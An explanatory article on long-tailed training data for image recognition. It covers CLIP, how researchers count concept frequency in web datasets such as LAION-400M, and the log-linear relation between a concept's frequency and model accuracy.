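# Predicting image recognition failures from how often concepts and settings appear in training data

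## What image recognition models learn from, and what it means for a concept to be rare

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. Most systems today are neural networks, programs with millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using a large collection of example pictures. In these collections, a few things appear constantly and most things hardly at all, which can drastically lower accuracy on the rare things. Parashar, Lin and colleagues found in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) that CLIP, a widely used model that learns from pictures and their captions, reaches up to 80% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. Yet its accuracy stays under 10% on one of those kinds, a small North American snake called the night snake.

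### Classifiers with a fixed list of labels

The older design is a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Someone settles the list in advance and collects labelled pictures for every class on it. The network turns a picture into a vector *v*, a long list of numbers, and its last layer holds one weight vector *w* for each class. Multiplying the two gives the class a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

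$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot v}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot v}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right class for each labelled picture. A picture of class *k* moves *w*ₖ towards that picture's vector, while a picture of any other class moves *w*ₖ away from its vector by an amount proportional to the probability that the network wrongly gave to *k*.

In the ImageNet-LT benchmark, a rare class can have just 5 of the 115,846 training pictures. In one pass through the data, those 5 pictures push the model's score for the class up, and the other 115,841 push it down, most of them only slightly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, attribute the difficulty with rare classes to this shortage of examples, which gives them too few supervised updates.

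Such a classifier also cannot give an answer that is not on its list. Adding the night snake means finding and labelling pictures of night snakes, then training the classifier again.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

When OpenAI announced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), it said that hand-labelled datasets take a lot of labour to make and teach only a narrow set of concepts. CLIP avoids this by learning from text that people have already put next to pictures on the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million image-text pairs.

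The model consists of two networks. An image encoder φ turns a picture *x* into a vector, and a text encoder ψ turns a caption *t* into a vector of the same length. Training draws a batch of *N* pairs and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, which makes an *N* × *N* grid with the true pairs on the diagonal. The encoders then change so that the diagonal similarities rise and the others fall. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, give the quantity that training minimises, which in slightly rearranged form is

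$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{e^{\phi(x_i)\cdot\psi(t_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_i)\cdot\psi(t_j)/T}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{e^{\phi(x_i)\cdot\psi(t_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)\cdot\psi(t_i)/T}}$$

The first half of the formula is for picking the right caption for a picture, and the second is for picking the right picture for a caption. *T* is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the formula favours the highest similarity. The formula uses the same softmax as the ordinary classifier, except that the possible answers are the captions in the batch. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involves over a billion comparisons between pictures and captions.

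Most of those combinations are easy. When a batch includes a photo of a night snake on gravel, the other captions are mostly about things like kitchens, handbags and football, so the words "snake" and "gravel" are usually enough to match the photo to its caption. Training pushes the encoders to distinguish one snake species from another only when the batch also contains similar snakes. Batches with both a night snake and similar snakes are rare if night snakes are rare in the data.

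Once training is over, CLIP can classify pictures for a task it has no labelled examples for. This is zero-shot classification:

1. Write each class name into a short caption, such as "a photo of a night snake".
2. Run every caption through the text encoder.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder.
4. Choose the class whose caption vector is most similar to the picture's vector.

The wording of the caption affects accuracy slightly. Parashar and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, an open dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. It scored 60.7% on ImageNet with bare class names, 62.5% with "a photo of" in front, and 62.9% with a set of templates OpenAI wrote by hand. OpenAI's own best model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures.

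The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading. It means that the model got no labelled examples *for this task*, but the 400 million web pairs may still contain many pictures of the class. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) keep the term in quotation marks for this reason in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They attribute much of CLIP's success to its training data containing the tested concepts.

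Many chatbots that accept pictures use an image encoder trained this way. Qu and Xie describe LLaVA, a leading open example. Its CLIP image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small connecting network translates those into the kind of vector that a language model takes as input. Further training on questions and answers about pictures tunes the connector and the language model together. The language model receives information about the picture only through the encoder, so if the encoder gives two snakes nearly the same vectors, the language model will not be able to tell them apart. Parashar and colleagues found that LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4V, both from 2023, failed to recognise a night snake.

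### Concepts, settings and frequency

A *concept* is a kind of thing that a model may be asked to recognise, such as an object class, a species or an activity. Udandarao and colleagues listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including "goldfish", "brushing teeth" and "abbey". When a test used whole sentences, they took the nouns, so "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat". Qu and Xie reduce each word in a caption to its dictionary form, discard words like "the", and treat each remaining word as a concept.

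A *setting* is what surrounds a concept in a picture: the other objects, the background, the place, the light, or the style. A common concept can appear in a rare setting, such as a broom next to something that brooms seldom appear with. Counting brooms will not reveal that the setting is rare.

*Concept frequency* is the number of training examples in which a concept appears. Whether a concept is rare therefore depends on the dataset. House sparrows are common around the world but could still be rare in a dataset of studio photographs.

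Sorting concepts from most to least frequent nearly always gives the same shape, with a short, high *head* of common concepts and a *long tail* of many concepts that each appear rarely. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) describes an extreme case, a dataset of 3.7 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It covers 48 species and subspecies, but 2,109,009 of the pictures show domestic cows. The researchers capped every class at 100,000 pictures before training, which cut the dataset to 816,495. The cap doesn't add pictures to rare classes, so a class that had 20 still has 20, while the largest has 100,000.

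### Why an average hides the tail

*Per-class accuracy* is the share of a class's test pictures that the model names correctly. The figures below are invented and describe a wildlife camera whose test pictures include each class in the same proportion as its training pictures.

| Animal | Training pictures | Test pictures | Named correctly | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 90,000 | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
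| Rabbit | 9,000 | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Bobcat | 900 | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| Ringtail | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The model is right on 93% of all 10,000 test pictures, which is very nearly its accuracy on dogs. Averaging the four per-class accuracies instead gives 61%. This is a better warning of the weak classes, but it works here only because there are so few classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and tests them equally. If a model's accuracy were 10% on ten of them and 80% on the other 990, the average would be 79.3%, and anyone who read only that score would have no reason to suspect that the model did so badly on ten classes.

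The table also shows why researchers plot frequencies on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis 90 centimetres long, with dogs at the far end, the rabbit would sit at 9 centimetres, the bobcat at 9 millimetres and the ringtail at 1 millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives every multiplication by ten the same width, so the rare classes are spread far enough apart to distinguish. It also suits the data, because accuracy tends to rise by about the same number of points each time frequency grows tenfold. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, and Udandarao and colleagues left the rarest concepts, those with a count of zero, out of their plot of concept distributions.

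### From balanced datasets to web data

For years researchers rarely had to think about rare concepts, because dataset builders evened out the number of pictures per class. ImageNet became the field's main benchmark through a yearly competition that began in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Its largest class has only 1.78 times as many training pictures as its smallest. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) lists this ratio for fifteen datasets. It was 10 or less for most of the older ones, and 435 for iNaturalist.

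The dataset comes from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify photographs of wild plants and animals. Nobody balanced the number of photographs per species, but the dataset leaves out the species with the fewest observations. Of about 54,000 classes in the archive, over 19,000 had a single observation, and the researchers kept only the 5,089 that at least 20 different people had recorded. They also put all of a photographer's pictures of a species in either the training data or the test data, so that a model could not score higher by recognising someone's camera or back garden.

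The best network scored 68%, against 80% for the same network on ImageNet. Accuracy rose with the number of training pictures per class, but it varied a great deal among classes with similar counts. Reptiles averaged 122 training pictures per species and 46% accuracy, while fungi averaged 48 pictures and 74% accuracy. Frequency clearly affected accuracy, but so did how hard the species in a group are to tell apart.

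In 2019, Liu and colleagues instead made a balanced dataset unbalanced. They discarded pictures from ImageNet until the class sizes followed a steep curve, from 1,280 pictures down to 5, and called the result ImageNet-LT. They kept the test set balanced. They did the same to Places, a dataset of scenes, and introduced a practice that others adopted of reporting separate scores for many-shot classes (over 100 training pictures), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (under 20). *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) counts 391 many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT, and warns that high accuracy over all classes does not imply high accuracy on the few-shot ones.

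These benchmarks are still in use. *LIFT+* (2025) tests on both and on a 2018 edition of iNaturalist. The table's ratios for these three datasets follow from the class sizes listed in that paper.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Classes | Largest class ÷ smallest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet (2012) | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 1.78 |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 579,184 | 5,089 | 435 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 437,500 | 8,142 | 500 |
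| ImageNet-LT | 115,800 | 1,000 | 256 |
| Places-LT | 62,500 | 365 | 996 |

*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) argued that labelling more pictures would not eliminate rare categories. LVIS is a dataset for finding and outlining objects in everyday scenes. Its pictures came from COCO, an earlier dataset with 80 categories, but the annotators could name anything from a vocabulary of 1,723. In the first 5,000 pictures they found 977 categories, half of which had nine or fewer objects. Further pictures added examples of these categories but also introduced new rare ones. The finished version has 100,000 training pictures, yet 337 of its 1,203 categories still appear in ten or fewer, according to *MosaicFusion* (2023). A standard detector trained on a half-finished release scored 27.7 on frequent categories and 3.2 on rare ones, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed objects and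 false alarms.

These datasets all have labels, so anyone can look up how frequent a class is, but web data has no such labels. The rules for collecting web data strongly affect how many examples of rare concepts it contains. In *Conceptual 12M*, an early effort to catch rare concepts, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) loosened the filters used for an older dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures. That dataset included only tidy captions, with names replaced by general words such as "actor". Its filters excluded a picture of a jellyfish, for example, because the caption was mostly a string of nouns with no prepositions. Changpinyo and colleagues kept most names, except those of people, and collected 12.4 million pairs. The number of captions containing "mangosteen" rose from 0 to 212, "sumo" from 1 to 661 and "jellyfish" from 456 to 2,901.

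The looser rules also let in worse captions. In a rough check of 100 examples, 76.6% of captions fitted their picture well, compared with 90.3% for the older dataset. Some of the gain also comes from the dataset being larger. The number of jellyfish captions grew more than sixfold while the dataset grew nearly fourfold, so their share of it less than doubled.

CLIP's training set is over thirty times larger, and OpenAI never released it. OpenAI tried to balance the set by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. Parashar and colleagues examined the query statistics of MetaCLIP, a later model built using the same method, and found that the average query brought in about 1,200 pairs, while more than half brought in fewer than 50. Queries also overlap ("sneaker" and "running shoes"), and a picture found by searching for "keyboard" often shows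 a mouse too. The cap reduces the number of pairs from common queries, but it can't add pictures of rare concepts that aren't on the web.

The older benchmarks don't show which concepts are rare in web data. *VL-LTR* (2021) lists results on Places-LT for the classifier of Liu and colleagues, whose accuracy drops from 44.7% on many-shot classes to 25.3% on few-shot ones. Zero-shot CLIP gets 37.5% on the many-shot classes and 40.1% on the few-shot ones. The few-shot classes are rare in Places-LT because images of them were removed to make the dataset, which didn't change how often they appear on the web.

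Udandarao and colleagues found a long tail in open web datasets, with over two-thirds of the concepts appearing at almost negligible frequencies. The same concepts tended to be rare across four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, with correlations between concept frequencies of 0.63 to 0.97. An open dataset is therefore a fair but imperfect substitute for an undisclosed one. But LAION-400M has captions and no labels, so anyone counting its night snakes has to search the captions or the pictures.

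## Counting how often a concept appears in training data

Captions take far fewer computing resources to search than pictures. The text of LAION-400M takes up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, while the full dataset takes up about 10 terabytes. Parashar and colleagues therefore counted from captions alone. Udandarao and colleagues searched the pictures as well.

### Counting captions

The simplest way to count a concept in captions is to search for a word. Qu and Xie count a concept whenever its dictionary form appears in a LAION-400M caption. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) also uses counts from those captions to sort the ImageNet classes into 25 groups of 40. Such counts can easily be wrong, because a search for "sneaker" misses captions that use "running shoes", and a search for "tiger" also finds captions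 about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods.

Parashar and colleagues try to correct for both problems:

1. Ask a language model, ChatGPT, for common ways of referring to the concept. For "tiger" these include "Panthera tigris".
2. Find every caption that contains the concept's name or a synonym, by plain string matching.
3. Show each of these captions to a second language model, Llama 2, along with a definition of the concept, and ask whether the caption uses the word in that sense.
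4. Discard the captions with the wrong sense and count the rest.

Including synonyms can greatly change a concept's count. "ATM" appears ten times as often in LAION as "cash machine", so searching only for "cash machine" would miss most cash machines.

String matching is fast, taking five hours to retrieve 400 million matching captions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image-caption pairs. Filtering is slow because Llama 2 has to process every caption retrieved for each concept.

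Nobody has labelled these web pairs, so there is no correct count to compare with. Parashar and colleagues instead downloaded 32 image-text pairs per concept and looked at them. They then adjusted the definition they gave Llama 2 until over 85% of the captions it kept were right. The wording of the definition affected the results. For example, "Samoyed" is a dog breed in ImageNet, but one of the available definitions described a people of northwestern Siberia.

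This check is fairly weak. If 28 of 32 captions are right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%, and choosing the definition that does best on those same 32 pairs makes the result look better than it is. But concept frequencies differ by factors of thousands, so a count that is 15% too high will hardly change a concept's place on a logarithmic scale. The check also doesn't measure how many tigers the search missed. Missed examples are more worrying, because a search could miss nearly all the examples of one concept and hardly any of another.

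### Counting captions and pictures together

Udandarao and colleagues count the image-caption pairs in which a concept appears in both the image and the caption. This count is the concept's *matched frequency*. They check both because a caption can mention a tiger that isn't in the picture or leave out one that is.

The 4,029 concepts come from 17 classification datasets, 2 datasets for matching pictures to sentences, and 8 for generating pictures from text. The list excludes concepts that were ambiguous or had fewer than five test examples. It therefore covers only what these benchmarks test, and anyone interested in another concept has to add it and search the training data again.

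A program picks out the nouns in the captions, reduces words to their dictionary forms and builds an index that lists the captions containing each word. For a name of several words, it looks up each word and keeps the captions that contain all of them. The words needn't be next to each other, so "a snake crossing the road at night" counts towards "night snake". The index doesn't include synonyms.

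For the pictures, the researchers used RAM++, a network that takes a picture and a list of concepts and estimates the probability that each concept is in the picture. GPT-4 wrote a short description of every concept to help RAM++ with synonyms and related categories. It described a tench, for example, as a greenish or brownish freshwater fish with reddish fins. The researchers tagged a picture with a concept if the probability was at least 0.7. They chose this threshold because 0.5 and 0.6 let in more pictures that didn't fit the concept, and they preferred missing some real examples to including wrong ones.

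The last step is to keep only the pairs that appear in both lists.

For LAION-400M, tagging the pictures took 2,070 hours (86 days) on one GPU machine, and building the word index took 7,200 hours (300 days) on one ordinary server. For CC-3M, an older dataset of about 3 million tidy captions, the same steps took 16 and 54 hours. The work can be split between many machines. Udandarao and colleagues published their counts, so nobody needs to repeat this for the same concepts and datasets.

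The same searches also measure how badly captions fit their pictures. Udandarao and colleagues call a pair misaligned if the caption and the picture share none of the 4,029 concepts. They then checked 200 random pairs by hand in four of the datasets, marking a pair as misaligned if the caption was irrelevant to the picture.

| Dataset | Misaligned, automatic count | Misaligned, checked by hand |
|---|---:|---:|
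| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | – |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The two columns are close, which is good evidence for the automatic method. YFCC-15M does worst because its captions come from users of the photo site Flickr, who often write about a photo's context instead of describing the photo. Even 5% of LAION-400M is about 22 million image-text pairs.

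However, these percentages count an image and its caption as misaligned only if they have no concept in common. A photo of a man holding a night snake, captioned "man on holiday", isn't misaligned because both include "man", but it doesn't help a model learn the words "night snake". Among pictures that show a particular concept, the share whose captions don't name it can be far higher than the percentages in the table.

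Requiring both the caption and the image to match makes sense for counting a concept, but for removing one from a dataset, either match should be enough. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes experiments on models trained without certain concepts. The researchers removed a pair if the text contained the concept's name *or* the image was likely to show it. If they had required both, a picture of a zebra captioned as a giraffe would have stayed in the data.

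### One concept counted both ways

In this invented example, someone wants to count the pictures of cranes, meaning the birds, in a dataset of 10 million image-caption pairs. The birds appear in 2,500 pictures. Of the captions for those pictures, 1,300 include the word "crane", 100 use only a synonym such as "Grus", and 1,100 don't name the bird ("dawn over the marsh"). Another 4,500 captions are about construction cranes. A further 200 are about the bird but belong to pictures without one, such as maps of its migration.

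| Method | Step | Pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| Captions with synonyms | Caption contains "crane" or a synonym | 6,100 |
| | Llama 2 removes the construction cranes | **1,600** |
| Captions and pictures | Caption contains "crane" | 6,000 |
| | RAM++ tags the picture as a crane | 2,600 |
| | Both | **1,060** |

The example assumes that Llama 2 makes no mistakes but RAM++ does. RAM++ correctly tags 2,000 of the 2,500 cranes and wrongly tags 600 herons and storks as cranes. It tags 1,040 of the 1,300 cranes that have "crane" in the caption. Captions also wrongly call 20 of the mistagged herons cranes, so 1,060 images have both the tag and the word in the caption.

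For CLIP, the right target is probably 1,400 rather than 2,500, because CLIP learns what "crane" looks like from the 1,400 pairs where the picture shows the bird and the caption names it. The first method's count is 14% above that target and the second's is 24% below it. A plain search for "crane" gives 6,000, more than four times the target.

On a logarithmic scale, where a factor of ten is one unit, the errors are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.63. The first two would hardly matter on a plot that runs from ten examples to a million, but the third could make a fairly rare bird look common.

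### DataConcept

RAM++ has to process every image again whenever someone adds a concept to the list. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DataConcept, a public dataset of 128 million image-text pairs tagged using a much longer list of concepts and intended to save others from repeating the tagging.

The pairs come from DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from the web. The researchers could download only 79% of its ready-made subset of 128 million by September 2024 because many links had died, so they drew a new random sample from the full collection. Dead links are a problem when counting pictures in an older web dataset, because the model may have learned from pictures that are no longer available.

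They built the tags in four steps:

1. They combined the 4,029 concepts with label lists from RAM++ and two other datasets, V3Det and OpenImages. They merged plurals, spelling variants and near-identical names such as "tv" and "television", but kept similar animals like the hedgehog and the porcupine apart. This left 19,261 concepts.
2. RAM++ tagged the pictures. With so many similar concepts to choose from it gave out too many tags, so they raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 left many more pictures with no tags.
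3. GroundingDINO, a network that finds objects from a written description, looked for each tagged concept and drew a box around it. It did this at four image resolutions, and a further step merged the overlapping boxes. Concepts that it couldn't locate were dropped.
4. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that writes text about pictures, wrote a new caption from the picture, the old caption and the list of concepts.

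DataConcept has 486 million annotations, or nearly four per picture. "Man" alone accounts for 21 million, while the median concept has 489. Of the 12,253 concepts that appear, 57% have 1,000 annotations or fewer. Udandarao and colleagues found the same kind of long tail. These annotation counts can overstate how many pictures contain a concept, because GroundingDINO can mark five men in one picture. Counting each concept once per picture gives the number of pictures.

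Ghosh and colleagues also checked how often captions name the tagged concepts. In a sample of a million pairs, the original captions contained the exact name only 3.9% of the time. The loosest matching, which accepted synonyms and similar spellings, raised this to 33%. Many of the most common tags are things like "wall", "floor" and "hand", which few people would mention in a caption. The new captions contained the exact name 51% of the time, but Qwen2-VL was given the list of concepts when it wrote them, so this can't confirm that the tags are right.

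The published tags let other researchers count concepts without doing their own tagging, and Ghosh and colleagues use them to choose more balanced training batches. But the tags only cover concepts on a list that someone wrote. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts learned features instead of named concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an image's vector from a small number of reusable features, and a feature's frequency is the number of images in which it is active. This method could find rare things that nobody had listed. Someone would still have to look at the images to work out what each feature represents, and a feature may not match any concept people would name.

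### When the training data is secret

None of these methods works directly on OpenAI's CLIP because its training pairs are secret. Parashar and colleagues used counts from LAION instead and found that CLIP's accuracy was also lower on classes that were rare in LAION.

Udandarao and colleagues point out that this works because the same concepts tend to be rare in different web datasets. This is true even of datasets as different as the tidy CC-3M and LAION-400M, whose captions are the descriptions that web pages attach to their images. Concept frequencies in YFCC-15M had a correlation of 0.97 with those in CC-12M and 0.96 with those in CC-3M, while the correlation between CC-12M and CC-3M was 0.79. The correlations with LAION-400M were lower, at 0.63 for CC-3M, 0.74 for CC-12M and 0.76 for YFCC-15M.

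This is good enough for listing concepts that are probably rare in a secret model's training data, which someone can then test, but it is much less useful for estimating the count of a particular concept. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of counts that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, and for the three LAION-400M figures that share is only 40% to 58%. Correlations on raw counts also depend mostly on the few very common concepts, so they can be high even when the counts for rare concepts disagree.

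An individual concept's frequency can differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to the web as a whole. For example, the filters used for CC-3M removed every caption with the word "mangosteen". A company might also buy or commission pictures of its own products or of a rare disease, and these pictures would be missing from any count of public data. If the company rewrote its captions, as Ghosh and colleagues did, the matched frequencies would change even though the pictures stayed the same. The size of the secret dataset also matters, because a concept that makes up the same share of the data has ten times as many examples if there are ten times as many pairs.

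Some researchers use a more distant substitute, the frequency of a word in books. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compares how accurately Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL recognize each emotion with how often the emotion's name appears in Google Books. These counts are free and easy to look up, but they measure how often people write a word, which may have little to do with how often they photograph the thing. The paper also warns that Chinese words for emotions tend to have several meanings, which inflates their counts.

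### Errors to check for

**Ambiguous names** make counts too high, and they are especially common among the most frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues list "watch", "bear", "fly", "bridge" and "face" as examples. Class names can also overlap. One texture test has both "dotted" and "polka dotted", and both "smeared" and "stained", which people use interchangeably. Parashar and colleagues found that this test didn't follow the usual relation between frequency and accuracy. Reading fifty random captions for a concept is an easy way to find out whether its name has another common meaning. For overlapping classes, someone first has to decide where one class ends and the other begins.

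**Unnamed objects** make caption counts too low, because people tend to leave out what is obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana", although most bananas in shops are yellow. The size of the error varies between concepts, so caption counts can even put two concepts in the wrong order. For example, a caption is far more likely to name a sumo wrestler than the floor he is standing on. A concept that appears in many more image tags than captions is worth checking, because either the captions omit it or the tagger wrongly detects it.

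**Tagger mistakes** are worst for rare concepts that look like common ones. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* lists the tags that RAM++ gave to a single snake photo. At a threshold of 0.7, they include more than 30 kinds of snake. At 0.8, 17 kinds remain, along with "iguana". Drawing a box around the snake doesn't identify its species.

When a concept is rare, even a very low error rate can produce more false tags than true ones. Suppose 400 of 400 million pictures show a night snake, and the tagger wrongly applies the label to one in 100,000 of the others. That gives about 4,000 false tags and at most 400 true ones. Requiring the caption to match removes most of the false tags, but only if the two searches make their mistakes on different pictures. The caption "A snake crossing the road at night" passes the search for "night snake", and the tagger could easily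 mislabel its picture too. If a species is rare, someone who can recognise it needs to check the matched pictures.

**Zero counts** often mean the search failed. Parashar and colleagues found at most one LAION image each for "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation", two classes in a satellite image test. Satellite images are rare in LAION, but few people would use those words in a caption anyway. Full car names such as "Audi S6 Sedan 2011" also retrieved few images, so the researchers had to accept partial matches. In DataConcept, 7,008 of the 19,261 listed concepts have no annotations. Ghosh and colleagues say their strict thresholds left extremely rare concepts under-represented.

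When a concept's count is zero, accuracy can help show whether the concept is missing from the data or the count failed to find it. Udandarao and colleagues found that models trained on LAION-400M were right 47% to 60% of the time on concepts with a matched frequency of zero. Many of those concepts were therefore probably in the data. Models trained on the much smaller CC-3M were right only 4% to 5% of the time, which is closer to what we would expect if the concepts were missing.

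A count of zero is even less informative when it comes from searching only a sample. If a random sample of one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M contains no night snakes, the full dataset could still contain 1,200.

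## Relating accuracy to frequency

Once every concept has a count, someone can compare the counts with accuracy. A straight line on a logarithmic axis often fits well:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

The slope *b* is how many percentage points accuracy rises when frequency grows tenfold. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so *a* is the accuracy the line predicts for a concept with a single example. If *a* and *b* are both 10, the line predicts 30% accuracy with 100 examples, 40% with 1,000 and 50% with 10,000. Going from 30% to 40% takes 900 more examples, and from 40% to 50% takes another 9,000. With this slope, doubling the examples adds about 3 points, because the logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. Researchers call this a *log-linear relation*.

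### Fitting the line

Udandarao and colleagues used roughly this procedure, which works for any model with a labelled test set and a list of concept counts:

1. Work out the model's accuracy on each concept separately.
2. Sort the concepts into bins along the logarithmic axis, such as 1–10 and 10–100, and average the accuracies in each bin.
3. Drop bins with very few concepts, because one odd concept could change their averages a lot. The usual rule finds the range that covers the middle half of the bin sizes, and drops any bin whose size lies more than 1.5 times the width of that range outside it.
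4. Fit *a* and *b* by least squares.
5. Calculate the Pearson correlation *r* between log frequency and accuracy. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no straight-line trend.
6. Test whether *r* could easily have come from chance. With *n* points, the test uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

A large *t* means that a correlation this strong would seldom appear if frequency and accuracy were unrelated. The usual threshold is a less than 5% probability of that happening. With four data points, *r* has to exceed 0.95 to meet that threshold, while with eleven it has to exceed 0.60.

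Averaging accuracy within frequency bins makes the trend easier to see, but it hides how much accuracy varies among concepts with similar counts. The correlation across individual concepts is much weaker. A high *r* between bin averages shows that common concepts are recognized more accurately as a group, but not that the fitted line can predict the accuracy of a particular concept.

The main fits leave out concepts with a count of zero. When Udandarao and colleagues put these concepts into the lowest bin, where they made up 60% to 70% of the total, the trend remained.

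### Results for ten CLIP models

The main experiment covered ten CLIP models and four training datasets. The researchers tested the models on 17 classification datasets, which include everyday objects, scenes, textures, satellite images, bird species, aircraft and human activities. The average accuracies for each frequency bin in the table come from the paper's appendix. *b* and *a* come from a least-squares line fitted to the four averages, with each average placed at the middle of its bin on the logarithmic axis. RN (ResNet) and ViT (Vision Transformer) are two image encoder designs, and ViT-L-14 is the largest encoder tested.

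| Training data | Encoder | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | *b* | *a* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CC-3M | RN50 | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% | 10.4 | 7 |
| CC-3M | ViT-B-16 | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.2 | 6 |
| CC-12M | RN50 | 21.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% | 50.4% | 9.8 | 15 |
| CC-12M | ViT-B-16 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.8 | 18 |
| YFCC-15M | RN50 | 19.6% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 40.0% | 7.1 | 15 |
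| YFCC-15M | RN101 | 22.1% | 25.7% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 7.4 | 17 |
| YFCC-15M | ViT-B-16 | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.2 | 21 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-32 | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 6.1 | 42 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-16 | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.0 | 48 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L-14 | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% | 5.9 | 55 |

For every model, accuracy rises from each bin to the next, and the correlation between the bin averages and log frequency is 0.98 or 0.99. But the slope depends on the training data. A tenfold increase in frequency goes with accuracy about 9 to 11 points higher for the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, 7 points higher for YFCC-15M and 6 points higher for LAION-400M.

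The intercept varies far more. LAION-400M models score 46% to 59% on concepts with counts of 1 to 10, which is better than either CC-3M model does on concepts with thousands of examples. This is probably due in part to undercounting, since a strict search of 400 million pairs can miss most examples of a concept. The larger dataset also has many more pictures of related things, and a model trained on many kinds of snake needs fewer examples to recognize another. Because the same count corresponds to different accuracy in each dataset, every dataset needs its own line.

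Accuracy also follows the line only approximately. For the smallest LAION-400M model, ViT-B-32, accuracy rises by 4 points from the lowest frequency bin to the next, then by 5, then by 9. Undercounting could flatten the lower end like this, because some concepts in the lowest bin are much more common than their counts indicate.

Increasing model size seems to raise accuracy at every concept frequency without changing the slope of the line much. Replacing ViT-B-32 with ViT-L-14 raises accuracy by about 12 points in every bin, so the gap between rare and common concepts stays nearly the same. This comparison covers only three models, and Udandarao and colleagues leave open how size affects the slope.

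The trend was also there for retrieval, where a model has to find the picture that goes with a caption, or the caption that goes with a picture. The researchers tested this on two datasets, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, mainly using Recall@10, the share of searches in which the right answer is among the model's ten best matches. They also varied:

- the wording of the class captions, using the bare name, "A photo of a" and an average over 80 templates;
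- the counts, using only captions, only pictures, or both;
- the probability at which the picture tagger counted a concept as present, using 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7;
- the training method, using two modified versions of CLIP called CyCLIP and SLIP.

None of these changes removed the trend, so it doesn't depend on one way of counting or testing.

### The dip among very common concepts

In the CC-3M and CC-12M classification plots, accuracy drops slightly for the most common concepts, those with counts above about 10,000. Udandarao and colleagues examined these concepts and suggest two causes. Many have ambiguous names, such as "watch", which inflate their counts. Others are very broad, such as "dog", which covers every breed, so accuracy depends heavily on which dogs are in the test pictures.

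The 95% confidence intervals are wider at this end, which fits the explanation, but a bin with fewer concepts would also have wider intervals. The researchers didn't test either cause directly, for example by recounting the ambiguous names by meaning. Without such a test, the dip isn't good evidence that more examples make a model worse.

### Image generators

The same study also covered 24 image generators, with 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters, and took concept counts from a fifth dataset, LAION-Aesthetics. Each generator made four pictures for every prompt in eight test sets. Automatic scores for the pictures' attractiveness and their match to the prompt rose with the log of concept frequency. The trend was slightly less pronounced for these generators, which the researchers attributed to the tested concepts being common. Human ratings taken from an earlier benchmark were inconsistent.

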